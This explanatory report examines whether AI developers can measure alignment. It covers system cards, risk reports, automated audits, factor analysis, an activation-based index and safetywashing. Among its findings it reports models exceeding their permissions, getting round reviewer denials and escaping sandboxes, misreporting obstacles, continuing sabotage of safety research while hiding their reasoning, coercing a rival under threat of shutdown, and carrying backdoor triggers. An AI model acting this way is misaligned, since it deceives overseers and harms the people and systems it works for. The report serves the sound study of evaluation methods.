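# Can AI developers measure how aligned their systems are?

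## What a developer would be estimating

An AI model's alignment is the degree to which it tries to behave as its developer intends. Two large AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now publish judgements of how aligned their own models are. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) stated "moderate confidence" that the model Claude Mythos Preview would not attempt any of several seriously harmful actions, such as undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic's staff use the model as an agent that writes and runs code and carries out long tasks, often with little human involvement. The company gave it more freedom than earlier models partly because it seemed more trustworthy.

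A developer tests a model in some situations and then deploys it in others. OpenAI, in a post on measuring alignment, describes the aim as understanding how far one can trust a model in every situation it might encounter. Nobody can test the model in all of them, so the company relies on proxies, meaning tests and observations in narrower settings, and then has to judge how well the results carry over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case in which they did not. During limited internal use, a model for long-running tasks failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

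### The basic terms

Alignment concerns what a model tries to do, regardless of its skill. A coding model that tries to fix a bug as asked but breaks the program through incompetence is aligned on that task. "Tries" here refers to what the behaviour aims at and doesn't imply that the model has wishes. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* also separates motives from knowledge or morality, and notes that an AI could run a phishing attack in perfect alignment with a scammer. In that example, the standard is the user's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic judge their models against their own rules, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic calls its constitution. By a developer's standard, the phishing model is misaligned if the developer's rules forbid phishing.

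Propensity is how often a model attempts a given kind of action in given circumstances. Capability is what the model can do when it tries. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes OpenAI tests of its model GPT-6 Astra that illustrate both. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that were outside the task. With production safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol pursued them in 56% of runs and Astra in none, which is a difference in propensity. On a set of 226 hacking challenges from the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, a difference in capability.

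An alignment assessment is the set of tests, audits and observations from which a developer judges a model's propensities, usually before release, though it can also follow an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the open internet. To look for others, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that scan flagged. It found no other case as severe.

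Developers publish their findings in two kinds of document. A system card reports the tests of one model at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and a page on whether the models deceive users about obstacles in their work. In a risk report, published periodically, a developer gives its overall estimate of risk and argues for it. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

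Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ten of them occur. The idea applies to alignment confidence, which is how confident a developer says it is that its model will not act against the developer's intentions in ways that matter. This report uses the term for convenience; it is not a standard industry metric.

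### Four things "how aligned is it?" can mean

OpenAI announced Astra as the most intelligent and most aligned model available. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects that the system card supports only the narrower claim that Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests and, in a simulation of employees' coding sessions, set off about half as many high-severity warnings. It asks OpenAI to say "better on the evals" if that is what it means. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon conceded that such metrics do not solve alignment, but maintained that Astra was in some real sense more aligned than Sol. The two sides were partly talking about different quantities. At least four are involved, and they are measured in different units.

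One is an average score for behaviour on a set of tests. The developer runs the model through $N$ scenarios, a person or another AI model gives each a mark $s_i$, and the score is the mean:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The average score is measured in points on the marker's scale, or as the share of scenarios passed. It depends on the test set and the marker as well as the model, so adding twenty scenarios about flattery may change the average even if the model stays the same. Someone could show that a published average is wrong by rerunning the same scenarios and getting a clearly different mean, or by rereading the transcripts and finding that the marker had misjudged them. Bad behaviour outside the tests does not contradict the average, but it is evidence that the average was a poor guide to how the model behaves.

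The rate of a named failure over a stated range of uses is more concrete. It is measured in failures per opportunity, and the main difficulty is deciding what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic reports that in less than 0.0002% of completions (single stretches of model output), or fewer than two in a million, Mythos Preview took a forbidden shortcut around an obstacle and was dishonest about it or tried to make it harder to notice. If a long task took 500 completions (an invented figure), two in a million completions could still mean one task in a thousand. The count also includes only the cases that Anthropic's automated monitoring caught. If people reread a random sample of the completions that the monitoring had passed and found more such cases than the rate allows, that would show the figure is wrong.

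A failure rate also has no meaning without stated circumstances, so Sol has no single rate of misbehaviour. When an automatic reviewer denied Sol permission for an action, Sol tried to get round the denial 5.3% of the time, but it went for the honeypots in 56% of runs.

A developer could also estimate the probability that its model has unwanted goals nobody has found, but the estimate is meaningless without a threshold for what counts as having them. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which unwanted goals are active across most of what a model does and may be hidden, from context-dependent misalignment, in which unwanted behaviour appears only in certain, possibly rare, circumstances. It places both on a spectrum and suggests roughly measuring a model's position by the fraction of all possible inputs that would set off misaligned computation, if one could read the model's internals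 perfectly. An assessor who gives a 2% probability of hidden goals therefore has to say what fraction of inputs would have to trigger them, and how bad they would have to be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly does this when it rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely ("pervasive" corresponds roughly to "coherent").

It is harder to show that such a probability is wrong. Finding a hidden goal settles the question for that model, but a 2% estimate allows for one such discovery in fifty. The discovery still counts against the assessor, and more heavily if the estimate was lower. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because investigators would also find nothing if a goal were well hidden. Only estimates for many models, checked later against the truth, could show that the assessor is badly calibrated.

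Lastly, a developer may mean the expected harm from misalignment, given how people use the model and what guards it. A simple way to write it is

$$H = \sum_k p_k \, h_k \, u_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ is present, $h_k$ the harm it would do over some period if nothing stopped it, and $u_k$ the share of that harm that gets past the safeguards. The unit is harm per period, which could be dollars, lives or added chance of a disaster. Anthropic's April report gives priority to ways in which a model could greatly raise the likelihood of later catastrophes, and offers as an example a proportional increase of 50% or more. The August report has a similar build, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* reconstructs it. Anthropic takes expected catastrophic harm that goes unmitigated, separates known misalignment from unknown misalignment of the pervasive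 and context-dependent kinds, factors each part into three terms, and rates terms as "high", "low" or "somewhat low" where the formula would take numbers.

Losses larger or more frequent than predicted would show that an estimate of expected harm is wrong. Nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to find that out, so the practical approach is to test the factors used in the estimate. For example, if the estimate assumes a monitor will miss a tenth of misbehaviour, but the monitor misses half of what testers plant, the estimate is too low, regardless of what losses have occurred so far.

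The expected harm from a model can rise even as its behaviour on tests improves. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder and more dangerous climbs.

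### Two invented models

Suppose a company has two coding models, Heron and Plover. Every number in this example is invented.

| Quantity | Heron | Plover | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the company's behaviour tests, out of 100 | 94 | 89 | Heron |
| Unauthorised file deletions per million coding tasks | 40 | 5 | Plover |
| Assessor's probability of hidden unwanted goals | 1% | 4% | Heron |
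| Expected harm per year, in dollars | 2.5 million | 2.25 million | Plover |

Plover flatters its users, and many of the company's scenarios test for flattery, which lowers its average score. Heron seldom flatters but tends to delete files that are in its way. The assessor is more suspicious of Plover because it was trained with a new method and is better at hiding what it has done, so a clean audit of it is less reassuring.

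Each model does 10 million tasks a year, the safeguards stop half of the deletions it attempts, and each deletion that gets through costs 10,000 dollars. Heron attempts 400 deletions a year, so 200 get through and cost 2 million dollars. Plover attempts 50, so 25 get through and cost 250,000 dollars. If a model had hidden goals, they would do 100 million dollars of damage a year, half of which the safeguards would stop. A 1% chance of hidden goals therefore adds 500,000 dollars to Heron's expected annual harm, and a 4% chance adds 2 million dollars to Plover's.

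Suppose the company, impressed by Plover's low deletion rate, lets it work without safeguards. Its 50 deletions now cost 500,000 dollars and the hidden-goals term doubles to 4 million, for a total of 4.5 million against Heron's 2.5 million. The ranking has reversed, although Plover itself hasn't changed. A company that says "Plover is more aligned" tells its customers very little unless it also says which row of the table it means and, for the last row, which safeguards are in place.

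### Facts about the model and beliefs about it

The average score and the failure rate describe the model together with a set of tests or a range of uses. The rate at which Plover deletes files does not depend on whether anyone counts the deletions. The company's estimate of that rate may be off, but more counting will usually bring it closer.

The probability of hidden goals is a different kind of quantity, a measure of the assessor's uncertainty. Given a definition of what counts, Plover either has such goals or lacks them. If a further audit finds nothing and the assessor lowers the probability from 4% to 2%, Plover has not changed, and a colleague who has not seen the audit can stay at 4% without making a mistake. Expected harm combines both kinds of quantity because the assessor's probability is one of its factors. With the safeguards on, the move from 4% to 2% cuts Plover's expected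 harm from $2.25 million to $1.25 million, even though the model, its work and its safeguards are the same.

A company can report that a new model behaves better and still be less confident about what it will do. Mythos Preview had better test results than earlier models, but Anthropic was less confident than it had been with those models that it would not attempt the harmful actions on the company's list. One reason was that the new model was more capable, including at some kinds of covert action, which somewhat undermined the assessment.

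People can also agree on a rate and draw opposite conclusions from it. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats Astra's zero in the honeypot test as a bad sign, because a model that recognised the trap would leave it alone. Isaac King, another commentator, objected that by this reasoning any result would have been bad news. The writer replied that a fall of up to roughly 50 to 75% would have been welcome, and that only a fall to almost nothing looked suspicious. Both accept the zero but disagree about how much it should change the probability they assign to something being hidden. That depends on how likely a trustworthy model would be to produce a zero, and how likely a merely careful one would be.

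### What developers publish

No developer appears to publish a single number for alignment confidence. OpenAI's post on measurement describes three approaches (fixed tests, observation of real use, and adversarial probing by AI agents) without combining them. The company publishes separate test scores, of which Sol's 5.3% is typical, and describes the overall picture in words. According to its GPT-6.2 summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

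Anthropic also publishes scores, and it adds verbal ratings of the risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Because that rates risk, it is closest to expected harm, whereas "moderate confidence" that a model would not attempt something is a degree of belief about its propensities. A reader would need to know what range of numbers the company had in mind to judge whether either phrase was well calibrated.

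## Whether alignment can be put on one scale

Anthropic produces something close to a single number for behaviour, though developers publish none for their confidence that a system is aligned. Anthropic's automated tests yield a score for "misaligned behavior", a catch-all covering both help with human misuse and harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists failures separately: getting round restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions, carrying out other agents' unauthorised requests, and breaking the company's rules for behaviour.

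A combined score is easiest to defend if deception, sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), destructive shortcuts and help with misuse all come from one underlying trait. If they are separate traits, the score averages different things, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

### Whether a test measures what it is named for

Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and extroversion, which nobody can observe directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named for. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out that a sudoku race is a poor intelligence test, however accurately it is timed, if solving puzzles quickly doesn't reflect what we mean by intelligence. For *Measuring What Matters*, they led a review of 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) with 29 expert reviewers. About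 half of the papers describing these benchmarks gave no clear definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) begins by distinguishing claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is an observable outcome, such as whether a coding agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. A construct is a trait inferred from outcomes, such as honesty. "The agent deleted protected files in 2% of our scenarios" (an invented figure) is a claim about a criterion, and anyone with the transcripts can check it. "The agent is careful" is a claim about a construct and needs an argument that those scenarios are a fair sample of situations that call for care, while "The agent is aligned" needs a much longer argument.

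If a developer scored safety by how often a model declines questions about suicide and self-harm, a model that declined every such question would get full marks while leaving a person in crisis without help. Anthropic counts this as a failure, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) also concedes that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on tests that someone built.

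Standard checks of construct validity compare the results of different tests. Two tests of honesty should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with tests of other traits. If they agree just as well with tests of other traits, the traits may be one trait, or the tests may share a flaw, such as a judge that prefers one model's style.

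### How an automated audit produces scores

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model probes another in many scenarios, and a judge model scores the second model's behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes Anthropic's version.

1. Anthropic keeps a list of about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They include attempts at misuse, opportunities for misaligned behaviour with high or low stakes, and routine work for simulated users.
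2. An investigator model acts out a scenario. It can write the target's standing instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, or insert turns that the target never wrote. It can also rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations.
3. The target model responds. In some newer sessions it works with real tools on isolated computers, sometimes on copies of Anthropic's own code.
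4. A judge model reads the session and scores it on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum of 10. They range from "user deception" and "reckless tool-use" to "warmth".
5. Anthropic averages the scores on each dimension over all sessions and adds a 95% confidence interval.

Two investigator models each ran the full list, which gives about 2,300 sessions per target. One investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails, and the other was Mythos Preview itself, which Anthropic found far better at drawing out worrying behaviour. Each also judged its own sessions.

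Using Mythos Preview to grade itself risks leniency, but Anthropic found no sign of it. There was no metric on which the model did significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better under the other. However, both investigators are Claude models and could share blind spots. Anthropic also ran Petri 2.0, its smaller public audit tool, with judges from three companies and 362 investigations per model. An earlier version of Mythos Preview scored best or close to best on the safety metrics. This makes it less likely that the good scores are due to a Claude judge's preferences, although Anthropic designed both tools.

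"Misaligned behavior" is one of the dimensions the judge scores directly. Anthropic defines it in words, without a formula for weighing different failures, so the judge decides case by case how much a lie counts relative to a deleted file. The choice of scenarios also affects the weighting. If few scenarios give a model the chance to fail in a particular way, that failure can have little effect on the average.

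Averaging also hides how failures are distributed. Suppose a judge scores 100 sessions from each of two models, with 1 meaning harmless. The first model gets 99 scores of 1 and a single 10, and the second gets 91 scores of 1 and nine of 2. Both average 1.09, but most people would worry more about the first. A developer can instead report the share of sessions that score at or above a threshold. With a threshold of 6, the first model's share is 1% and the second's is zero. Anthropic did this for one trait of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of that model's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for letting a suspicion of being tested shape a choice.

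The choice of scenarios can also bias comparisons. Anthropic built some test sessions from real ones in which Opus 4.6 or early versions of Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly. A new model that was equally reckless, but in other situations, would look better than it should. Anthropic acknowledges this bias but doubts that it was large, because the results barely changed with which model's sessions it used.

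### The case for a common factor

Suppose a researcher scores many models on many behaviours and finds that those which lie less also flatter less and destroy less. Factor analysis is the standard method for testing whether one underlying quantity could account for such a pattern. In its simplest form,

$$x_{i,d} = \lambda_d \, g_i + e_{i,d}$$

where $x_{i,d}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on behaviour $d$, $g_i$ is its level on the common factor, $\lambda_d$ is how strongly the behaviour reflects that factor, and $e_{i,d}$ is everything else. If every $\lambda_d$ is large and positive and the leftovers are small, $g_i$ is a fair summary of the model. The choice of weights then hardly matters, because a model that is better on one behaviour is better on nearly all of them.

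*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) applies the method to 37 alignment behaviours and reports that they share a general factor. It concludes that alignment may be as unified as capability, citing Ilić and Gignac (2024), who studied 591 language models and found that one factor explained 66% of the variance in their capabilities. An earlier study of 29 models on 27 cognitive tasks found three factors, so the number of factors can depend on which models and tasks are included.

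A general factor across models shows that models with good scores on some behaviours tend to have good scores on others, but it doesn't explain why. A developer that works hard on honesty probably works hard on reducing sycophancy too, which would produce a correlation even if the behaviours had nothing in common inside the model. Capability alone may also raise a model's scores on many safety tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* warns that systematic bias in AI judges could mask real differences between models, and a judge that is biased towards one model's tone may give it higher marks on all 37 behaviours.

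Experiments on emergent misalignment avoid some of these problems because researchers change one behaviour and watch the others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. In some it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers.

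In one control, a model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. In another, models stayed normal when the training examples contained insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure as before, but the apparent intent behind it was different. One natural reading is that the misaligned model had learned something like "be the kind of assistant that harms its user", which affects far more than code. If so, several kinds of misbehaviour share something inside the model.

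*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tests the effect on a broader benchmark and on models of different sizes. The benchmark's categories of misalignment come from 13 earlier works, and each category appears in at least three of them. Because any fine-tuning can damage a model's alignment somewhat, the paper compares a model fine-tuned on insecure code with one fine-tuned on secure code and counts only the difference. For example, if a model scored 90 out of 100 for alignment before fine-tuning, and 86 after fine-tuning on secure code or 74 after fine-tuning on insecure code, only 12 of the 16 points lost in the insecure case would be due to the insecure content. A study without this comparison would overstate how far the bad behaviour had spread.

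The experiment shows that misaligned behaviors can have a common cause, but it doesn't establish whether the ordinary differences between released models fall along the same line. Training on 6,000 examples of undisclosed sabotage is a strong intervention, and even then roughly four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

### Failures that come apart

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Such a model has no single level of alignment even on one kind of behaviour, because its score depends on how many test prompts contain the trigger.

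Scores for released models also diverge, but less sharply. The GPT-6.2 models were weaker at reporting obstacles, while their other scores were steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, compared with Opus 5, the model improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. All three topics come under help with misuse, so scores can move in different directions even within one item on the list of failures.

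Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 also helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. A general willingness to help would explain both results. It would appear as a common factor in the data, but calling it alignment would be a mistake because it would improve one score and worsen the other.

Mythos Preview is a harder case, because its audit scores improved on almost every safety dimension but its results on two sets of outside tests were less favorable. In one set, testers placed models partway through a session in which an agent had already begun to undermine AI safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models continued, Mythos Preview's output differed from its private reasoning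 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6, which suggests concealment.

The testing firm Andon Labs had models run competing vending machine businesses in a simulation and told them that all but the most profitable would be shut down. Mythos Preview turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did nothing similar.

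None of this refutes the audit. Both outside groups tested earlier versions of the model, and the fall from 12% to 7% suggests that it was improving. Mythos Preview never compromised the research when it would have had to start the sabotage itself. But a general factor can exist alongside exceptions like these. Even if it explained two thirds of the differences between models, a third would remain unexplained, and there is no reason to assume that this third contains only harmless behaviours.

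### A score from inside the model

*Beyond Refusals* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single measure based on a model's internal workings, the Alignment Quality Index (AQI). As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point in space. The AQI scores how cleanly the points for safe inputs separate from the points for unsafe ones.

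The method first blends the layers into one point per input, with layer weights that it learns by pushing safe and unsafe examples apart. It then computes two standard statistics for clusters. The Xie–Beni index compares the spread within clusters to the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{XBI} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2}{n \cdot \min_{i \neq j} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2}$$

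Here $C_i$ is a cluster, $\mu_i$ is its centre and $n$ is the number of points. Lower values mean tighter, better separated clusters. The Calinski–Harabasz index divides the scatter between clusters, $\mathrm{Tr}(B_k)$, by the scatter within them, $\mathrm{Tr}(W_k)$, and adjusts for the number of clusters $k$:

$$\mathrm{CHI} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(B_k)}{\mathrm{Tr}(W_k)} \cdot \frac{n-k}{k-1}$$

Higher values are better. The AQI combines the two, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 by default:

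$$\mathrm{AQI} = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{XBI}} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \mathrm{CHI}$$

Borah and colleagues present this as a balance between local and global structure, but with two clusters of equal size, the two parts are proportional to each other. If $D$ is the squared distance between the centres and $W$ the total scatter within clusters, then $1/\mathrm{XBI} = nD/W$ and $\mathrm{CHI} = \frac{n-2}{4} \cdot nD/W$. Their test set contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so if those are the two clusters, no choice of $\lambda$ can change which model scores higher.

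They tried the index on variants of Llama-2-Chat 7B and compared it with two scores for the models' answers. One was G-Eval, in which GPT-4 marks answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other came from an AI judge. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Variant | AQI | G-Eval | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences between answers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained with human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
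| Fine-tuned with no safety signal | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Preference-trained, facing hostile prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The index put the four in the same order as the other scores, but Borah and colleagues are more interested in where it differs from them. When they added phrases such as "for educational use only" to unsafe requests, G-Eval rose from 0.32 to 0.81 while the AQI rose only from 0.34 to 0.42. When they fine-tuned the preference-trained model further on ordinary chat data, G-Eval barely changed (0.83 to 0.82) but the AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68. They interpret both results as evidence of misalignment that the answers didn't reveal.

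That is possible, but if disagreement with the behavioural scores counts as evidence that the index works better, agreement with them can't also count as evidence that it works. Settling the question would require independent evidence of which models went on to misbehave. The index also stayed nearly constant, between 0.84 and 0.81, when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random, while G-Eval fell from 0.82 to 0.42. The researchers count this stability as a strength, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know what users will receive, because the answers did get worse.

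Differences in topic and tone could also explain some of the separation more simply. The safe prompts come from a general knowledge test and include questions about the Battle of Hastings and the chemical symbol for iron, while the unsafe ones come from collections of hate speech and harmful requests. Even a model that recognises a harmful request may still help with it, so separation is better evidence that a model can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones than that it tends to act on the difference.

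The index covers little of what the other tests in this section measure. It uses single-line prompts labelled safe or unsafe, which cannot show whether an agent lies about its work, flatters its user or deletes files in its way. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that two labels miss degrees of harm, and that an AQI of 0.70 in one model may not mean the same as 0.70 in another. The second limitation rules out comparing models from different companies, which is the main reason people want a single scale.

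### Who sets the weights

If models fail in different ways, a single index has to weigh one kind of failure against another. The example below uses invented failure rates for two models and the index $I = \sum_d w_d r_d$, where $r_d$ is the rate of failure $d$ in percent and the weights $w_d$ add up to 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1% | 2% |
| Destructive acts | 4% | 1% |
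| Sycophancy | 10% | 10% |
| Index with equal weights | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Index with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Lower is better, so equal weights favour B. If deception gets a weight of 0.8 and the other failures get 0.1 each, A wins. Subtracting one index from the other shows where the ranking changes:

$$I_A - I_B = 3\,w_{\text{destructive}} - w_{\text{deception}}$$

A is better whenever deception is weighted more than three times as heavily as destructive acts. Sycophancy doesn't affect the ranking because the models are equally sycophantic, but it makes up two thirds of A's score under equal weights. A reader who saw only the 5.0 might conclude that A's main problem was sycophancy.

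Weighting failures equally is itself a judgment that one flattering answer matters as much as one act of destruction. Weighting each failure by the harm it does is more defensible, but the index then estimates expected harm, which depends on the user's circumstances. A company with good backups that relies on a model's reports has reason to prefer A, since it can restore lost files but may never notice a lie. A company without backups may prefer B. A developer could also refuse to trade the failures off and set a limit for each, but it would have to defend those limits too. Only A passes if the limits are 1.5% for deception and 5% for destructive acts, while only B passes if they are 3% and 2%.

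People who disagree about how bad each failure is may also disagree about whose wishes count. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) include this disagreement in their measure. They adapt a model of contention between people from computational social science and apply it to groups of humans and AI systems with conflicting goals. Their misalignment score depends on which agents and problem area one considers, and on how much the agents' weighted preferences conflict. They explore the score in simulations and two case studies, one about autonomous vehicles.

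A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, shows why those inputs matter. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model that automatically approves shift swaps. Of 100 staff, 60 are nurses who want automatic approval and 40 are managers who want to review each swap, so the model is in conflict with 40% of the staff. The figure is zero among the nurses alone and 100% among the managers. If each manager cares three times as much as each nurse, the weighted figure for the whole staff is 120 out of 180, or 67%. On a different question, such as whether patient records may leave the building, the figure could be zero, because everyone, including the model, might agree that they may not.

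A developer can avoid this problem by measuring alignment only against its own intentions. That is a legitimate thing to measure, and it keeps the target fixed. But the managers could not learn from even a perfect score whether the model does what they want.

### What an index is still good for

An index is easier to justify when a developer uses it to compare successive versions of a model on the same tests. The scenarios and weights stay the same, so a sudden change in the score is worth investigating even if nobody can say exactly what the score measures. OpenAI tracks results on fixed tests across model generations to find regressions. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, the company also tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment and considers that rate when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run.

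Combining many scores helps a developer tell whether a model has changed. If a developer checks 40 traits separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two false alarms on average from a model that hasn't changed. Averaging the 40 scores gives one test with one false-alarm rate. Random errors also partly cancel in the average, so a small decline across all the traits may show up there even when it is too small to see in any single trait.

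A single failure rate can serve the same purpose, provided the scenarios stay fixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Those drops are far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, but the 0.2-point gap between it and Mythos 5.2 is too small to distinguish from chance, because the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points if each model tried each scenario once.

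An average hides changes that cancel out. If a new version does three points better on biological weapons and three points worse on surveillance, an equally weighted index doesn't change, so a developer that wants to catch such a regression has to track the component scores as well.

Scores for different models also can't be compared directly if the test has changed. Anthropic added real computer tools and a new investigator to its audit for Mythos Preview, so it would have to rerun an older model under the new set-up to compare the two. The company keeps many of its scenarios private. If they leaked into training data, later models might learn to recognise them, and the score could improve with no change in how the models behave elsewhere.

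## Telling alignment apart from capability

When a new version of a model scores better on the same alignment tests, it may be better aligned with its developer's intentions or just more capable. Capability can also make it hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate act, and it can increase the harm a model does even while its conduct improves.

### Scores that rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on popular safety benchmarks follow general ability. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A company that trains a larger model can do this unintentionally if the model's size alone raises its score on a "safety" test.

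Their method has three steps.

1. They collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine, and put them in a table $B$ with one row per model. They rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They find the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the direction along which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capability score is $c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$, a weighted sum of its benchmark results. Among 26 chat models, this one component captured 70.8% of the variance.
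3. They orient each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and compute its Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares rankings. It is 100% if both scores put the models in the same order and −100% if the orders are opposite.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the mathematics scores of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

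| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
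| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely followed capability. The scores' correlations with the computing power used in training were mostly similar to their correlations with capability. The researchers suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to follow capability than tests of propensity. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test what it does. They still advise measuring the correlation for every benchmark, because they found intuition unreliable.

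Ren and colleagues regard the benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability as safe from safetywashing, since a company cannot improve those scores just by building a stronger model. But the scores are still not independent of capability. The Sycophancy score correlates with capability about as strongly, though negatively, as the capability benchmarks correlate with each other. WMDP is itself a capability test with the sign reversed, so a model scores well by not knowing the answers. It measures what a malicious user could learn from the model, not what the model tries to do.

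The most capable chat models in the study included Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, so the correlations may be quite different for the models of 2026. But the association between capability and good scores has not disappeared. Mythos Preview, which had better alignment scores, was also far more capable than any model Anthropic had trained before. One company's newest model can't establish a correlation, since developers improve both capability and alignment training over time. It does show that greater capability need not come with worse conduct, as it did on the sycophancy test in 2024.

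### What a high correlation leaves open

A test's scores can correlate strongly with capability even if the test does measure alignment. Among children aged six to twelve, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because both skills improve with age, but a reading test still measures reading. Similarly, developers that can afford more computing power may also put more work into alignment training. Their models would then score higher on both capability and alignment tests, even if neither trait caused the other.

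The size of the correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. Suppose a test score is the sum of a capability part and an unrelated propensity part, with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ across models. The ordinary correlation between the score and capability is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_p^2}}$$

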